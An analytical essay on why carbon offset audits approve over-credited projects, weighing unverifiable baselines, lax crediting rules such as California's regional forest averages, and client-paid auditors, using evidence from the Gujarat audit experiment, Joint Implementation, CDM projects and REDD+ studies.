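Even on additionality, auditors may have had more evidence than the strong version of the argument allows. Romm and colleagues describe a study of Joint Implementation, the smaller UN scheme, in which researchers reviewed a random sample of projects. The researchers found additionality claims implausible for 77% of the projects approved by Bureau Veritas, the largest auditor. For projects approved by other auditors, they found 12% implausible and another 46% questionable. The gap may partly reflect differences in the projects each firm received. But if outside reviewers could recognise so many claims as implausible, an auditor could have done so too.

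Even critics consider the counterfactual manageable for some types of project. Landfill waste gives off methane as it rots. If no law requires the operator to burn off the gas, and the operator doesn't sell it or use it to make electricity, credits are almost the only reason to burn it. Romm and colleagues say good credits are possible from landfill gas capture and certain cookstove projects. They say studies still find regular over-crediting in both, but that better tools and cautious accounting could fix it.

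The baseline is even simpler for durable carbon removal, such as taking CO2 out of the air with machines and storing it underground. Hardly anyone would pay to run the machines without credits or a subsidy, so the baseline is close to zero. The difficulty is instead in measuring how much CO2 is stored, which auditors can check. At Norway's Sleipner gas field, where the operator injects CO2 under the North Sea, faulty monitoring equipment inflated storage figures by about 30% between 2017 and 2021. Durable removal is still tiny in scale. According to Romm and colleagues, air capture and bioenergy plants with storage stored the equivalent of 0.001% of global emissions in 2023.

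Even a counterfactual that is easy to estimate can become unreliable if the developer can change it. Economists call this moral hazard, and *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (Bushnell 2010) lists it with adverse selection as a result of unequal information. Under Joint Implementation, some plants produced far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. An auditor who accepted the destroyed gas as a saving would have been wrong, but could have detected the scheme from past production records.

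Romm and colleagues therefore neither show nor claim that baselines in general are unverifiable. They call renewable energy, forest protection, changes in forest management and soil carbon generally unsuitable for offsetting, but they base that judgment as much on leakage and the risk that stored carbon later escapes as on additionality. Their review's title asks whether offsets are fixable, and the magazine Renewable Matter took its answer to be "Yes, if done properly". That reading is too generous because the market consists mostly of the project types Romm and colleagues reject.

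Romm and colleagues' main evidence that the problems are intractable is that more than 20 years of reform failed to solve them. This evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because the main schemes also continued to let the parties that wanted the credits hire the auditors. Reform could have failed even if baselines were hard but manageable, because auditors had little reason to manage them. Romm and colleagues also blame those incentives, and they don't try to separate the two causes.

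They recommend limiting offsets to projects that are very likely to be additional, which would spare auditors many of the judgments they are least equipped to make. Registries decide which project types qualify and how far below the best estimate a baseline must be set before an audit begins.

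## The case that the crediting rules are at fault

An auditor who does what the registry asks can still approve bad credits, no matter who pays for the audit. Registries ask auditors to check whether the developer followed the methodology, not whether the claimed tonnes are real.

Both defenders and critics of the market make this argument, and they draw opposite conclusions from it.

### What auditors are for

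Verra and IAVVB, the auditors' association, both say that auditors only apply the rules. In its reply to Giles and Coglianese, Verra added that the rules already account for uncertainty through required documents, deductions for leakage and credits held back against risk. When a rule proves too loose, Verra replaces it. It pointed to its new methodologies for forest protection and cookstoves, both approved by ICVCM, and complained that its critics were judging it by older ones. No project had yet completed registration under the new forest methodology, so its effect on audits was still unknown.

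Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, describes the auditor's job in much the same way. He told the climate news outlet Drilled that nobody asks auditors for an independent view on whether a developer's claims make sense. If the methodology is weak, he said, verification is "effectively window dressing", however well the auditor does it.

Drilled's reporter saw the file for one project in India whose developer claimed to have distributed at least 700,000 LED bulbs. It listed only about 20 interviews with users and gave their locations only by state. The project's location file was a map of India. Drilled suggests, but did not confirm, that the methodologies may not have required anything more specific.

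Giles and Coglianese reply that this is not how the market advertises audits. IAVVB itself, in a position paper that REDD-Monitor quotes, calls auditors "a foundational component of environmental market credibility". Others in the market have said that auditors independently confirm that a project achieves the reductions it claims. A buyer who reads that will reasonably think someone has checked the result. ICVCM's working group concedes that people sometimes take an audit for a full assessment of a credit's quality, when auditors mainly check conformity with set criteria.

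The group also gives reason to doubt Verra's comparison with financial audits. Financial auditors give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence in the accounts. Major audit firms remain cautious about offering this for carbon credits because the market has no consistent accounting and assurance framework.

The defence of auditors is stronger for some rules than for others. ICVCM requires the auditor, the registry or both to validate every element of an investment analysis. For the wind farm that needs credits at a power price of USD 50 but not at USD 52, that includes deciding whether USD 50 is a fair assumption. If the rules require conservative assumptions, an auditor checking conformity has to judge whether they are conservative, and one who accepts an implausible assumption can't blame the rules. The defence is strongest when the rules supply the number themselves,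 as in California.

### California's regional averages

California limits emissions from refineries, power plants and other large polluters, and lets them use credits for a small part of what they owe (8% until 2020, 4% from 2021 to 2025, and 6% now). The California Air Resources Board (CARB), a state agency, approves the rules and issues the credits. Most have gone to owners who promise to manage existing forests so that they hold more carbon. The owner gets a large batch at the start, calculated before deductions as:

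upfront credits = carbon in the forest now − average carbon over the next 100 years without the project

The owner models the second figure. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the logging in this scenario must be legal and financially feasible, but the owner need not intend to do it. The main safeguard is that the 100-year average can't fall below "common practice", the average carbon in forests of a broadly similar type in the same region. This stops owners from claiming that they would have cut everything down.

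In practice, the owners of 89% of the projects set a baseline within 5% of the minimum. The documents for one project describe using an optimisation method to get as close to the minimum as possible.

So the number of credits depended mostly on how CARB drew its regions. One of them, the Southern Cascades, runs from the wet Pacific coast to the dry foothills of the Sierra Nevada. Its average for mixed conifer forest is 121.8 tonnes of CO2 per acre, but the three areas that make it up are very different:

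| Part of the region | Average carbon (t CO2 per acre) | Upfront credits per acre for an average forest, before deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Wet western area | 150.5 | 28.7 |
| First drier area | 120.6 | 0 |
| Second drier area | 100.6 | 0 |

The owner of 10,000 acres of ordinary forest in the west could claim 287,000 credits, worth about USD 3.9 million at the price Badgley and colleagues use. A verifier could measure every tree there correctly and find nothing wrong. Owners in the drier areas would have less reason to apply, and most of the region's projects are in the west. Economists had predicted this adverse selection.

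### How Badgley and colleagues estimated the error

The researchers transcribed the public records of 65 projects, which had received 102.1 million upfront credits, about half of all the credits CARB had issued by September 2020. They first applied CARB's formula to this data, and their results matched the credits issued almost perfectly. This is good evidence that developers, verifiers and CARB had done the calculation as the rules required. It doesn't show that the field measurements were right, because the researchers took those from the developers' reports.

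They then changed only the regional average. They used the tree species each developer had reported to match the project to forest types in the US Forest Service's national inventory, and averaged only plots of those types in the same region. By these averages, the projects had received 30.0 million too many credits, or 29.4% of the total (90% confidence interval 20.1% to 37.8%), though a few projects had received too few.

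Badgley and colleagues accepted every project's claim that the owner would have logged, and measured only the error from the averages. Any credits for forests that nobody was going to cut would add to their estimate.

Their strangest case is a project in New Mexico that earned 4.4 million upfront credits. The forest was mainly Douglas fir and ponderosa pine, but the rules allowed the owner to enrol it as pinyon and juniper woodland. CARB's regional average for that type was zero, so any forest in the area would have qualified for credits. This one held less carbon than the average for similar forests and deserved no upfront credits. CARB raised the zero to 8.74 tonnes per acre in 2015, but the developer had used the earlier rules. A verifier who looked up the official figure under those rules would have confirmed that zero was correct.

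### The regulator's objections

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) rejected the study while it was still under review. In *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), the agency objects that the researchers tested only one part of the rules and ignored the legal and financial limits on logging. It also says that their narrower averages rest on small samples of unknown uncertainty, and that they merely compared the programme with their own method.

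The first objection is weak because legal and financial limits affect the credits only if they keep an owner's baseline above the regional minimum, and the records show that they seldom did.

The objection about samples is stronger. Pacific Forest Trust's *"Massive Over-Crediting" of California's forest offsets* (2021) likewise defends large regions as statistically robust, and narrower categories contain fewer plots. But the uncertainty was already known. Months before CARB's document appeared, ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* gave the study's range as 20 to 39 million credits. That range reflects sampling error in the forest inventory but not mistakes in matching projects to forest types, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Even so, adding more plots of dry pine doesn't improve the estimate for a wet fir forest. CARB's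 own categories can also contain few plots. It issued over 9.5 million upfront credits based on 79 plots in one part of Alaska.

The study compares the programme with an alternative method, as any estimate of over-crediting must. The disagreement is about what additionality means. CARB told ProPublica that any carbon above its baseline is additional. Under that definition, a badly chosen average can't cause over-crediting as long as everyone follows the rules.

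The Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group, had managed its land as wildlife habitat for years, but ProPublica reported that it earned millions from credits by claiming it could cut down trees. In AlterNet's republished version of the story, a CARB spokesman replied that regulators can't be expected "to essentially read the mind of each project developer". He added that an appeal court had found CARB's approach to additionality a reasonable reading of the law. The ruling means the credits are lawful, but it doesn't establish whether the trees would have been cut without the credits.

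Later work has mostly added to the doubts. Probst and colleagues, as noted earlier, found no statistically significant reductions from changes in forest management in the United States. *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* (Badgley, Chay and colleagues, 2022) examined the credits that CARB holds back as insurance, typically 17% to 19% of each project's total. According to REDD-Monitor's *Forest offsets go up in smoke in California's forever fire* (2022), the study found that the rules made no allowance for fires becoming more likely as the climate warms. Supporters of the rules disagree. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) reports that forest scientists and protocol experts at a CARB workshop considered the regional averages effective and the contributions for fire risk probably too high.

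At least one failure in California's offset program seems to have come from a lack of enforcement rather than a lax rule. After a fire, a project's owner must submit a verified estimate of the remaining carbon within 23 months. *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025) found that five years after a fire apparently destroyed a project in Oregon, neither CARB nor the owner had disclosed the project's condition.

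### Why lax rules last

Part of the answer for private registries is that they depend on developers' fees for income and compete for projects. Cullenward adds, in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Crisis of Confidence in Voluntary Carbon Offsets*, that there is no real consequence when credits fail the industry's own quality test. Their owners can still sell them with the same promise as good ones, often for less than a dollar a tonne.

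A common standard would make it safer for each registry to be strict, because its competitors would have to be strict too. But when ICVCM proposed one, Eco-Business' *'Welcome' or 'unworkable'* reports that Verra called it far too prescriptive and said its support for the initiative had been shaken. Gold Standard was more supportive, though it also asked for moderation. Verra may have had good practical reasons, and ICVCM has since approved some of Verra's methodologies, but the episode suggests that competition isn't the only reason rules stay loose.

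Developers can gain from a choice of methodologies even when none of them is lax. Suppose a forest developer can choose among four, each correct on average. For any one project, each methodology's baseline may be anywhere from 20% too low to 20% too high, with all errors in that range equally likely and independent of the other methodologies' errors. A developer who tries all four and picks the most generous will get a baseline that is 12% too high on average. In the forest example, that means 24% too many credits, and the auditor will find that the developer followed the chosen methodology perfectly. Real developers often have fewer methodologies to choose from, since methodologies cover different kinds of project, but they can also choose reference areas and forest categories within a methodology.

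The industry answers that outsiders can object before a methodology takes effect. Writing as head of IETA, Forrister says in *The importance of representing all voices when it comes to the climate* that new methodologies are science-based and open to public consultation, and that critics should present their views there. California held a public process lasting several years and still adopted an average of zero for a New Mexico woodland. Consultation also favours those with money at stake, who have reason to comment on every draft. When CARB proposed amendments to its wider regulation in 2026, the California Forest Carbon Coalition (2026) wrote in March and again in May.

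Registry fees can't be the whole explanation, because CARB is a public agency. It took its original averages from a private registry, the Climate Action Reserve, and kept them in its 2011 and 2014 rules, but it also had its own reasons to be generous. It describes credits as a cost-effective way for polluters to comply, and says it must balance new science against the need for a stable framework for investors. Cullenward, vice chair of a committee that advises on California's market, says the generous supply of credits held down the carbon price and spared refineries from having to change much.

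### Whether the rules are a separate cause

Much of this case is the other two explanations, auditor incentives and unverifiable baselines, applied to the people who write the rules. Like auditors, registries have a financial interest in claims. CARB's remark about reading minds is the argument that baselines can't be verified, which also explains why a regulator would use averages.

But uncertainty about the counterfactual doesn't explain why CARB chose such poor averages. Seeing that wet and dry forests had different amounts of carbon didn't require knowing what an owner would have done. The rules stated that merging areas would not change an average by more than 10%, but merging changed the average for the western part of the Southern Cascades by 19%. Anyone with the Forest Service's data could have found the mistake. The verifiers had no duty to look for it, because their job was to check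 projects against CARB's figures.

The narrow mandate is therefore a separate cause, even if the reasons for writing lax rules are familiar. If CARB had chosen and paid every verifier itself, and all had been impartial, they would still have approved the 30 million excess credits. The rules may be less to blame in Verra's older forest projects, since the researchers Ostfeld quotes put more of the blame on developers and auditors.

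Regulators adopted standard baselines partly because developers had found it easy to exaggerate under the CDM's project-by-project approach. A standard figure leaves an auditor less room to favour a client, but any mistake in it affects every project that uses it. Badgley and colleagues therefore want regulators to monitor results as credits are issued, and suggest evaluations by people with no financial interest in the programme. Those evaluators would need permission to conclude that a rule is wrong, which auditors checking conformity don't have.

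## Whether checkers not hired by the client do better

If the main problem is that developers choose and pay their auditors, then checkers appointed by someone else should reject many more bad claims. If nobody can verify a baseline, or if the rules allow inflated ones, changing who hires the auditor should matter much less. The cleanest test is an experiment on factory pollution in India, outside the carbon market. The two UN carbon schemes also offer some evidence, because governments and UN bodies that developers did not hire helped decide which projects earned credits.

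### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution leaving the boiler chimney and the waste pipe, and reports to the state regulator. The factory picks and pays the auditor, as a carbon project's developer does. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial, run with the regulator, in which about half the factories could no longer choose their auditor.

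Gujarat already had some of the safeguards that reformers now propose for carbon audits. Audit firms needed recertification every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average (about USD 480), although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

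The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 alone. In the reformed group, they assigned each plant a random auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the measurements in "back-checks", which were always unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

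Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers. The colleges found 59% of readings above it. Auditors favoured figures slightly under the limit, which make a factory look legal without attracting attention:

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
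|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factory falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about four fifths, but some false reporting continued, as the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant that had not hired it. So the improvement didn't come from honest firms volunteering for the reform while dishonest ones stayed away. Duflo and colleagues' comparison of these firms' reports with the back-checks points the same way, though the estimate is less precise and could be due to chance. Firms that know how to audit properly may still not do so when the client is paying and nobody checks, which helps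 explain how 21 different firms could have audited the over-credited projects that Giles and Coglianese collected.

Ostfeld cites an earlier study in which client-paid auditors reported pollution up to 70% lower than independent auditors did. That study is probably this experiment, and if so, the figure overstates the result. Duflo and colleagues describe readings under the reform as 50% to 70% higher, but their tables show that the reform removed 50% to 70% of the underreporting. If a plant emits 100 units and its auditor reports 80, removing 70% of the gap raises the report to 94, an increase of about 18%.

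Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

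Honest reports probably changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When a plant exceeded a limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants only slightly over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A stricter carbon auditor would therefore achieve little at a registry that was reluctant to refuse credits.

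Verra objects that random assignment could double the cost of an audit. Evidence from Gujarat, where the fee nearly doubled, gives this some support, but the old fee was low because it didn't cover the cost of the work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's costs at USD 1,300 per plant and its benefits at USD 7,300, based mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### What the experiment can't tell a carbon registry

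The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. They think the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor who faced back-checks would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the measurements, even an auditor with no client to please would have a reason to skip them.

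Two further results suggest that checking and pay each had their own effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, though the researchers did not randomise the timing and something else could have changed that season. Accuracy pay can't explain all of the reform's effect, because auditors in the reformed group were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, before it began. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants that were still hiring their own auditors, apparently because they realised that someone might check there too.

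A larger difficulty for carbon audits is that nobody can remeasure a counterfactual the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney. In the illustrative forest project, a second auditor could recount the cleared hectares and measure the carbon in the trees, but could only offer another estimate of the 1,000-hectare baseline. If the registry paid auditors according to how closely the two estimates agreed, it would reward them for guessing what other auditors would say. Two California verifiers who used the same faulty regional average would agree perfectly and receive the full bonus.

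The Gujarat experiment is therefore strong evidence that client payment corrupts audits of measurable things when no one checks the auditor's work. Carbon audits cover many such things. An auditor with nothing to gain from the developer would probably also judge baselines more fairly, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Joint Implementation's auditors

Joint Implementation, the smaller UN scheme, lets us compare actual carbon auditors. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, took a random sample of 60 projects, representative by country, type and size. They read each project's public documents to check when the developer had started the project and whether its investment analysis or other argument for additionality held up. They rated each claim plausible, questionable or not plausible. They call their ratings subjective, but they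 applied the same tests throughout.

Claims were implausible for 43% of the projects. These tended to be large ones, with 73% of the sample's credits. This is the study behind the gap between auditors that Romm and colleagues report:

| Auditor that approved the project | Not plausible | Questionable | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau Veritas | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| All others | 12% | 46% | 42% |

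The gap shows, at most, that some auditors were much stricter than others. Developers chose and paid all of them, so the gap isn't evidence of how client payment affects audits.

There is some evidence that developers moved to the most lenient auditor. Bureau Veritas worked on 56% of all Joint Implementation projects, which earned 78% of the credits. Its share grew towards the end of the period, while firms that had been popular earlier lost ground.

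But the projects were changing too. In 2012, Ukraine registered almost all of its 78 projects to prevent fires in coal waste heaps, at least four years after work on them began. Kollmuss and colleagues rate the environmental integrity of this type of project as low. They have serious concerns about more than 80% of the credits from Ukraine and Russia, but rate 70% of Poland's credits and 97% of Germany's as high in integrity. An auditor that worked mainly in Ukraine would have a bad record even if it was no more lenient than its competitors.

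The auditor percentages are raw shares, not adjusted for country or project type. Suppose all auditors were equally strict, and claims were implausible for 80% of projects in Ukraine and Russia but 10% elsewhere. Bureau Veritas would then have needed about 96% of its projects to be in those two countries to reach 77%, and the other auditors only about 3% of theirs to reach 12%. Such a complete split seems unlikely, though a less complete one would be enough if the rates differed more between countries or project types. The mix of projects could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

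Kollmuss and colleagues found that auditors often missed obvious mistakes and inconsistencies. Many of the auditors' expert statements were too brief to show how they had assessed the key requirements. Auditors can't observe what would have happened without a project, but that doesn't explain why they missed obvious mistakes.

### Approval with and without UN oversight

Joint Implementation had two routes to approval. Under Track 1, the host country could largely set its own rules, approve its own projects and issue the credits. Under Track 2, a UN supervisory committee reviewed the projects and each request for credits. Developers paid the auditors on both tracks, so comparing the tracks gives more evidence about the effect of oversight than about the effect of who pays the auditors.

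A much larger share of Track 2's credits came from project types that Kollmuss and colleagues consider sound. The committee also accredited the auditors but monitored only their Track 2 work, so a firm that approved a bad project under Track 1 had no sanction to fear. The comparison gives weak support to Verra's argument that oversight matters more than who pays. The researchers applied ratings of whole project types to each track, so they can't tell whether the committee judged individual claims any better. Developers with weak projects may have chosen Track 1, though that would still favour oversight if they did so to avoid the committee. Track 2 also handled only 3% of the credits.

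Developers did not hire the governments that approved Track 1 projects, and in theory those governments had good reason to be strict. A government had to cancel one allowance from its national emissions budget for every credit it issued, so a country that needed all its allowances would have had to cut emissions at home to make up for each worthless credit.

About 95% of Joint Implementation credits came from countries with large surpluses of allowances. To issue credits, their governments could cancel allowances they would never need, so they lost nothing if a credit was worthless. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Joint Implementation may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. This counts against the simplest version of the incentives argument, that the checker only needs to be independent of the developer, because the checker also has to lose something when it approves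 a bad claim.

### The UN board and Indian wind farms

The CDM's Executive Board, which developers neither chose nor hired, had the final say on every project. Projects reached the Board only after the host government and an auditor hired by the developer had approved them.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the results on Indian wind farms. They located 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of which the Board had registered for credits. They then looked for registered farms that were plainly better investments than farms built without credits. This avoided estimating each farm's profits, which would have required a lot of private data.

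A registered farm met this test if an unregistered farm in the same state and year was smaller, had less wind and was farther from a grid connection. Larger farms cost less per unit of capacity, and a distant connection costs more to build and wastes more power. If investors built the worse farm without credits, they would presumably have built the better one too. In 2011, for example, a 91.8-megawatt registered farm opened at Jangi in Gujarat. The same year, a developer without credits completed a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away, with weaker wind and 3 miles farther from the nearest substation.

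By this standard, 257 of the 476 registered farms would very likely have gone ahead anyway. They account for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, because the other 219 farms could also have been profitable without credits but lack a suitable neighbour to compare them with.

The method could give a wrong answer if the small farms had advantages that the data don't show, such as cheaper loans or a buyer willing to pay more for the power. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within the same village, among farms using the same turbine maker and among similar kinds of developer, and got a similar result each time. They calculate that a hidden factor could overturn the result only if it correlated almost perfectly with both the Board's decisions and a farm's need for credits.

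Calel and colleagues also find that a lottery would have given fewer credits to these blatant cases than the CDM did. This result reflects the whole process, including who applied, so it does not show that the Board's own decisions were worse than random. High application costs may have put off small wind farms, for which the credits might have made more difference. Calel and colleagues put much of the blame on the Indian authorities, who wanted projects that contributed as much as possible to sustainable development and so often favoured big farms in good locations. Political pressure and a lack of resources limited the Board's ability to investigate and reject projects the authorities sent it.

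The wind farms are a poor test of independent auditing because the independent body that had the final say still relied on documents from the developer and its auditor. An independent auditor with time to look for comparable farms might have done better.

The study is also a problem for the view that additionality is unverifiable. The researchers used wind records, grid maps and a list of neighbouring farms to show that about half the claims were almost certainly false. The Board could have had some of this evidence in time, but not all of it, because some of the comparison farms opened in the same year as the project. The CDM's rules relied instead on the developer's own investment analysis. Calel and colleagues note that developers often left out the data behind this analysis, and that the authorities couldn't verify the results even when developers included the data.

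### The UN board and Chinese manufacturers

Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, followed both firms that got approval and firms that did not. They collected data on 1,049 CDM projects proposed by Chinese manufacturers, mostly to recover waste heat, switch fuels or save energy. They linked about half the projects to official records of the firms' energy use and calculated emissions from those records.

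Of every 100 projects that firms proposed, 36 dropped out before reaching the Board, which registered 61 of the other 64. Chen and colleagues interpret the 36 as rejections at validation, which is done by an auditor the firm hires. If they are right, client-paid auditors stopped more than ten times as many projects as the independent Board did. That would be evidence against the view that auditors can't refuse the clients who pay them. But some firms may have withdrawn for other reasons, especially as the European Union stopped accepting credits from most new projects after 2012. Auditors may also have been strict because they knew the Board would review the projects next.

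The screening, whoever did it, responded to the evidence on paper. A project with a reported return of 23% a year was about 7 percentage points less likely to be registered than one with a return of 15%, compared with an average chance of 57%. A test of additionality should favor projects with lower returns, but the firm or its consultant supplied the return figures and had a strong incentive to report low ones.

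The researchers then compared each firm's emissions with those of similar manufacturers that had never applied:

| Firms | Emissions in the four years after the project's start, relative to similar firms that never applied |
|---|---|
| Registered a project | 49% higher |
| Proposed a project but did not register it | 25% higher |

The firms had forecast that their projects would cut emissions by roughly 20%. The gap between the two groups in the table isn't statistically significant, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if registration made no difference. Still, there is no sign that the process picked out firms whose emissions would fall. *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, describes the second group as rejected, but that group also includes any firms that withdrew.

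Emissions rose because the firms grew. Their emissions per unit of sales stayed flat, while output, sales and spending on inputs all went up. Chen and colleagues argue that the screening may have favoured growing firms. Suppose two factories each report that a heat-recovery unit would earn 6% a year at today's output. One expects flat sales and the other expects sales to rise by half. The unit is worth more to the growing factory, so that factory has a stronger reason to apply and go ahead, but the Board sees the same 6% return in both applications.

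Most of the 49% increase is therefore not an effect of the credits. Using an economic model, Chen, Ryan and Xu first attributed 40 percentage points to the kind of firm that took part and 9 to the projects, which made firms more efficient and so encouraged them to expand. Their revised version (2025) put the split at 35 and 14. VoxDev's headline, that offsets "actually raised emissions", applies only to the smaller part. Even that part may overstate the effect on the climate if the expanding factories took business from dirtier competitors, because a firm's own emissions records wouldn't show that shift.

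The model suggests that an honest checker would do better with better information, but not with stricter screening. In the 2024 version, 64% of registered firms needed the credits to invest, and about a third of the credits went to firms that didn't. When the researchers simulated a Board that required lower returns for approval, that share stayed close to 30%, because the tougher threshold drove away firms that needed the credits and firms that didn't in similar proportions.

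This result favours the view that baselines can't be verified, since the Board in the model has no client and tries to approve only projects that need the money. But the researchers assumed this honesty and did not test it. They also treated the auditor and the Board as a single screener, so they can't separate an auditor's lack of information from a client-paid auditor's reluctance to ask questions. The model shows that a well-meaning checker with poor information could approve many bad credits, but not whether the auditors were well-meaning.

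The Chinese evidence also supports the case against the rules. A typical proposal assumed that the firm's emissions would otherwise have stayed level and counted the efficiency gain as a saving. In the model, a firm receives credits for producing the same output with less fuel, even if it responds by producing more. An auditor could confirm that the firm had installed equipment that worked as promised, and approve the credits as the rules required, while the factory's total emissions rose.

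### Registries that appoint the auditor

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Some carbon registries have since moved away from that arrangement. Isometric, a registry for carbon removal, appoints the auditor itself, so developers can't replace a strict firm with a lenient one.

The Gujarat results suggest that having the registry appoint auditors is a useful first step, but that the registry also needs to pay a fee that covers the work, repeat some of the measurements and reward accuracy. Appointing auditors also makes the registry their client. If the registry earns more when it issues more credits, auditors who hope for another assignment may feel the same pressure from the registry that they felt from developers. The governments in Joint Implementation were also independent of developers, but that didn't make them careful.

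A good record at a removal registry would also be little evidence of how well checkers would do with forest protection or wind power, because measuring how much carbon dioxide a machine has stored is much closer to measuring a chimney's emissions than to deciding whether farmers would have cleared a forest.

A registry that credits forest projects could test this more directly by assigning auditors at random to half of its new projects, at a fixed fee, and letting the other developers hire their own. With enough projects, the two groups would be alike on average, so any difference in how far auditors cut the claims would come from who had hired and paid them. Nobody would need to know the true baselines. Sound audits would have to cut the claims by roughly three quarters, based on Probst and colleagues' estimate for avoided deforestation. If the assigned auditors cut them by only a tenth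 more than the others did, most of the problem would have to lie in the evidence or the rules.

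## Whether the baseline can be established after the fact

Anyone who claims that most forest credits are worthless must first estimate how much forest would have disappeared without the projects. Several research teams have published such estimates, which seems to refute the argument that nobody can know the counterfactual, but doesn't necessarily mean an auditor could estimate it at validation. The researchers used satellite images to look back over many projects, years after those projects had started, whereas an auditor at validation has to approve or reject one forecast for one forest.

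### How researchers estimate forest loss without a project

Most of these studies cover REDD+ projects, which earn credits by preventing deforestation or gradual forest degradation. The simplest approach is a matched comparison, in which researchers divide a project's forest into small plots, pair each with a plot outside the project that faces similar pressures, and compare how much forest the two groups lose. The outside plots show what would have happened without the project, as long as the groups don't differ in some other way that affects clearing.

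A large project may have no close match, so researchers often build one from several outside areas. They call the result a synthetic control:

estimated loss without the project = w₁ × loss in area 1 + w₂ × loss in area 2 + …

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) add up to one, and none is negative. Researchers choose them so that the mixture lost forest at the same rate as the project area in the years before the project. Suppose two outside areas, each as large as the illustrative forest project, lost these amounts (in hectares):

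| Year | Area A | Area B | Two thirds A, one third B | Project area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the project | 500 | 1,100 | 700 | 700 |
| Two years before | 600 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| One year before | 700 | 1,300 | 900 | 900 |
| First year of the project | 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

The mixture matches the project area's history exactly. In the project's first year, the mixture lost 600 hectares and the project area lost 400, so the project apparently saved 200 hectares. The developer had forecast a loss of 1,000 hectares and claimed to have saved 600. With a baseline of 600 hectares, the project would earn 40,000 credits instead of 200,000. Clearing slowed in both outside areas that year, perhaps because beef prices fell, and the developer could not have allowed for that slowdown in the forecast.

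West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, applied this method to 27 REDD+ projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each site, they drew 1,000 random circles of the same size across the country. They kept those whose surroundings had lost forest about as fast as the 10 kilometres around the project, then searched for the mixture of circles that best matched the site's past clearing and other characteristics. To test the method, they built controls using data from the first half of the years before each project and checked whether those controls matched the site in the second half.

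They also ran the procedure on areas that had no project, to see how large a gap chance alone could produce. If such areas often differ from their synthetic controls by 250 hectares, an apparent saving of 200 could easily be noise.

After the researchers dropped sites with a poor fit, 26 remained, and six of these had lost significantly less forest than their controls. Four of the six were in Peru and none were in Africa. Developers of the 18 projects with enough data had expected to earn 89 million credits by 2020. The published version of the study found that only 5.4 million of these, about 6%, represented real savings, according to TRT World's *Carbon offsets are failing to halt deforestation, says study*.

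*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls on 52 projects in 12 countries, split into 66 units, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*. Only a minority of the units had significantly reduced deforestation. But iDiv, a German research centre where one co-author works, stresses that many of the underperforming projects still brought partial climate gains.

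A team led by Cambridge researchers reached a similar conclusion. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that many projects meaningfully reduced forest loss, but registries issued almost eleven times as many credits as the savings justified, so only about 9% of the credits were real.

### What the critics of these studies found

According to the campaign group Third World Network, Verra disputed that the credits were worthless and questioned West and colleagues' method, but accepted there was room for improvement. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a much more detailed case against the study and called for its retraction or heavy revision. Five of them work for a company that sells data to forest projects, and another is an unpaid adviser to Verra.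 They disclose these interests, and readers can check most of their objections against the tables they provide.

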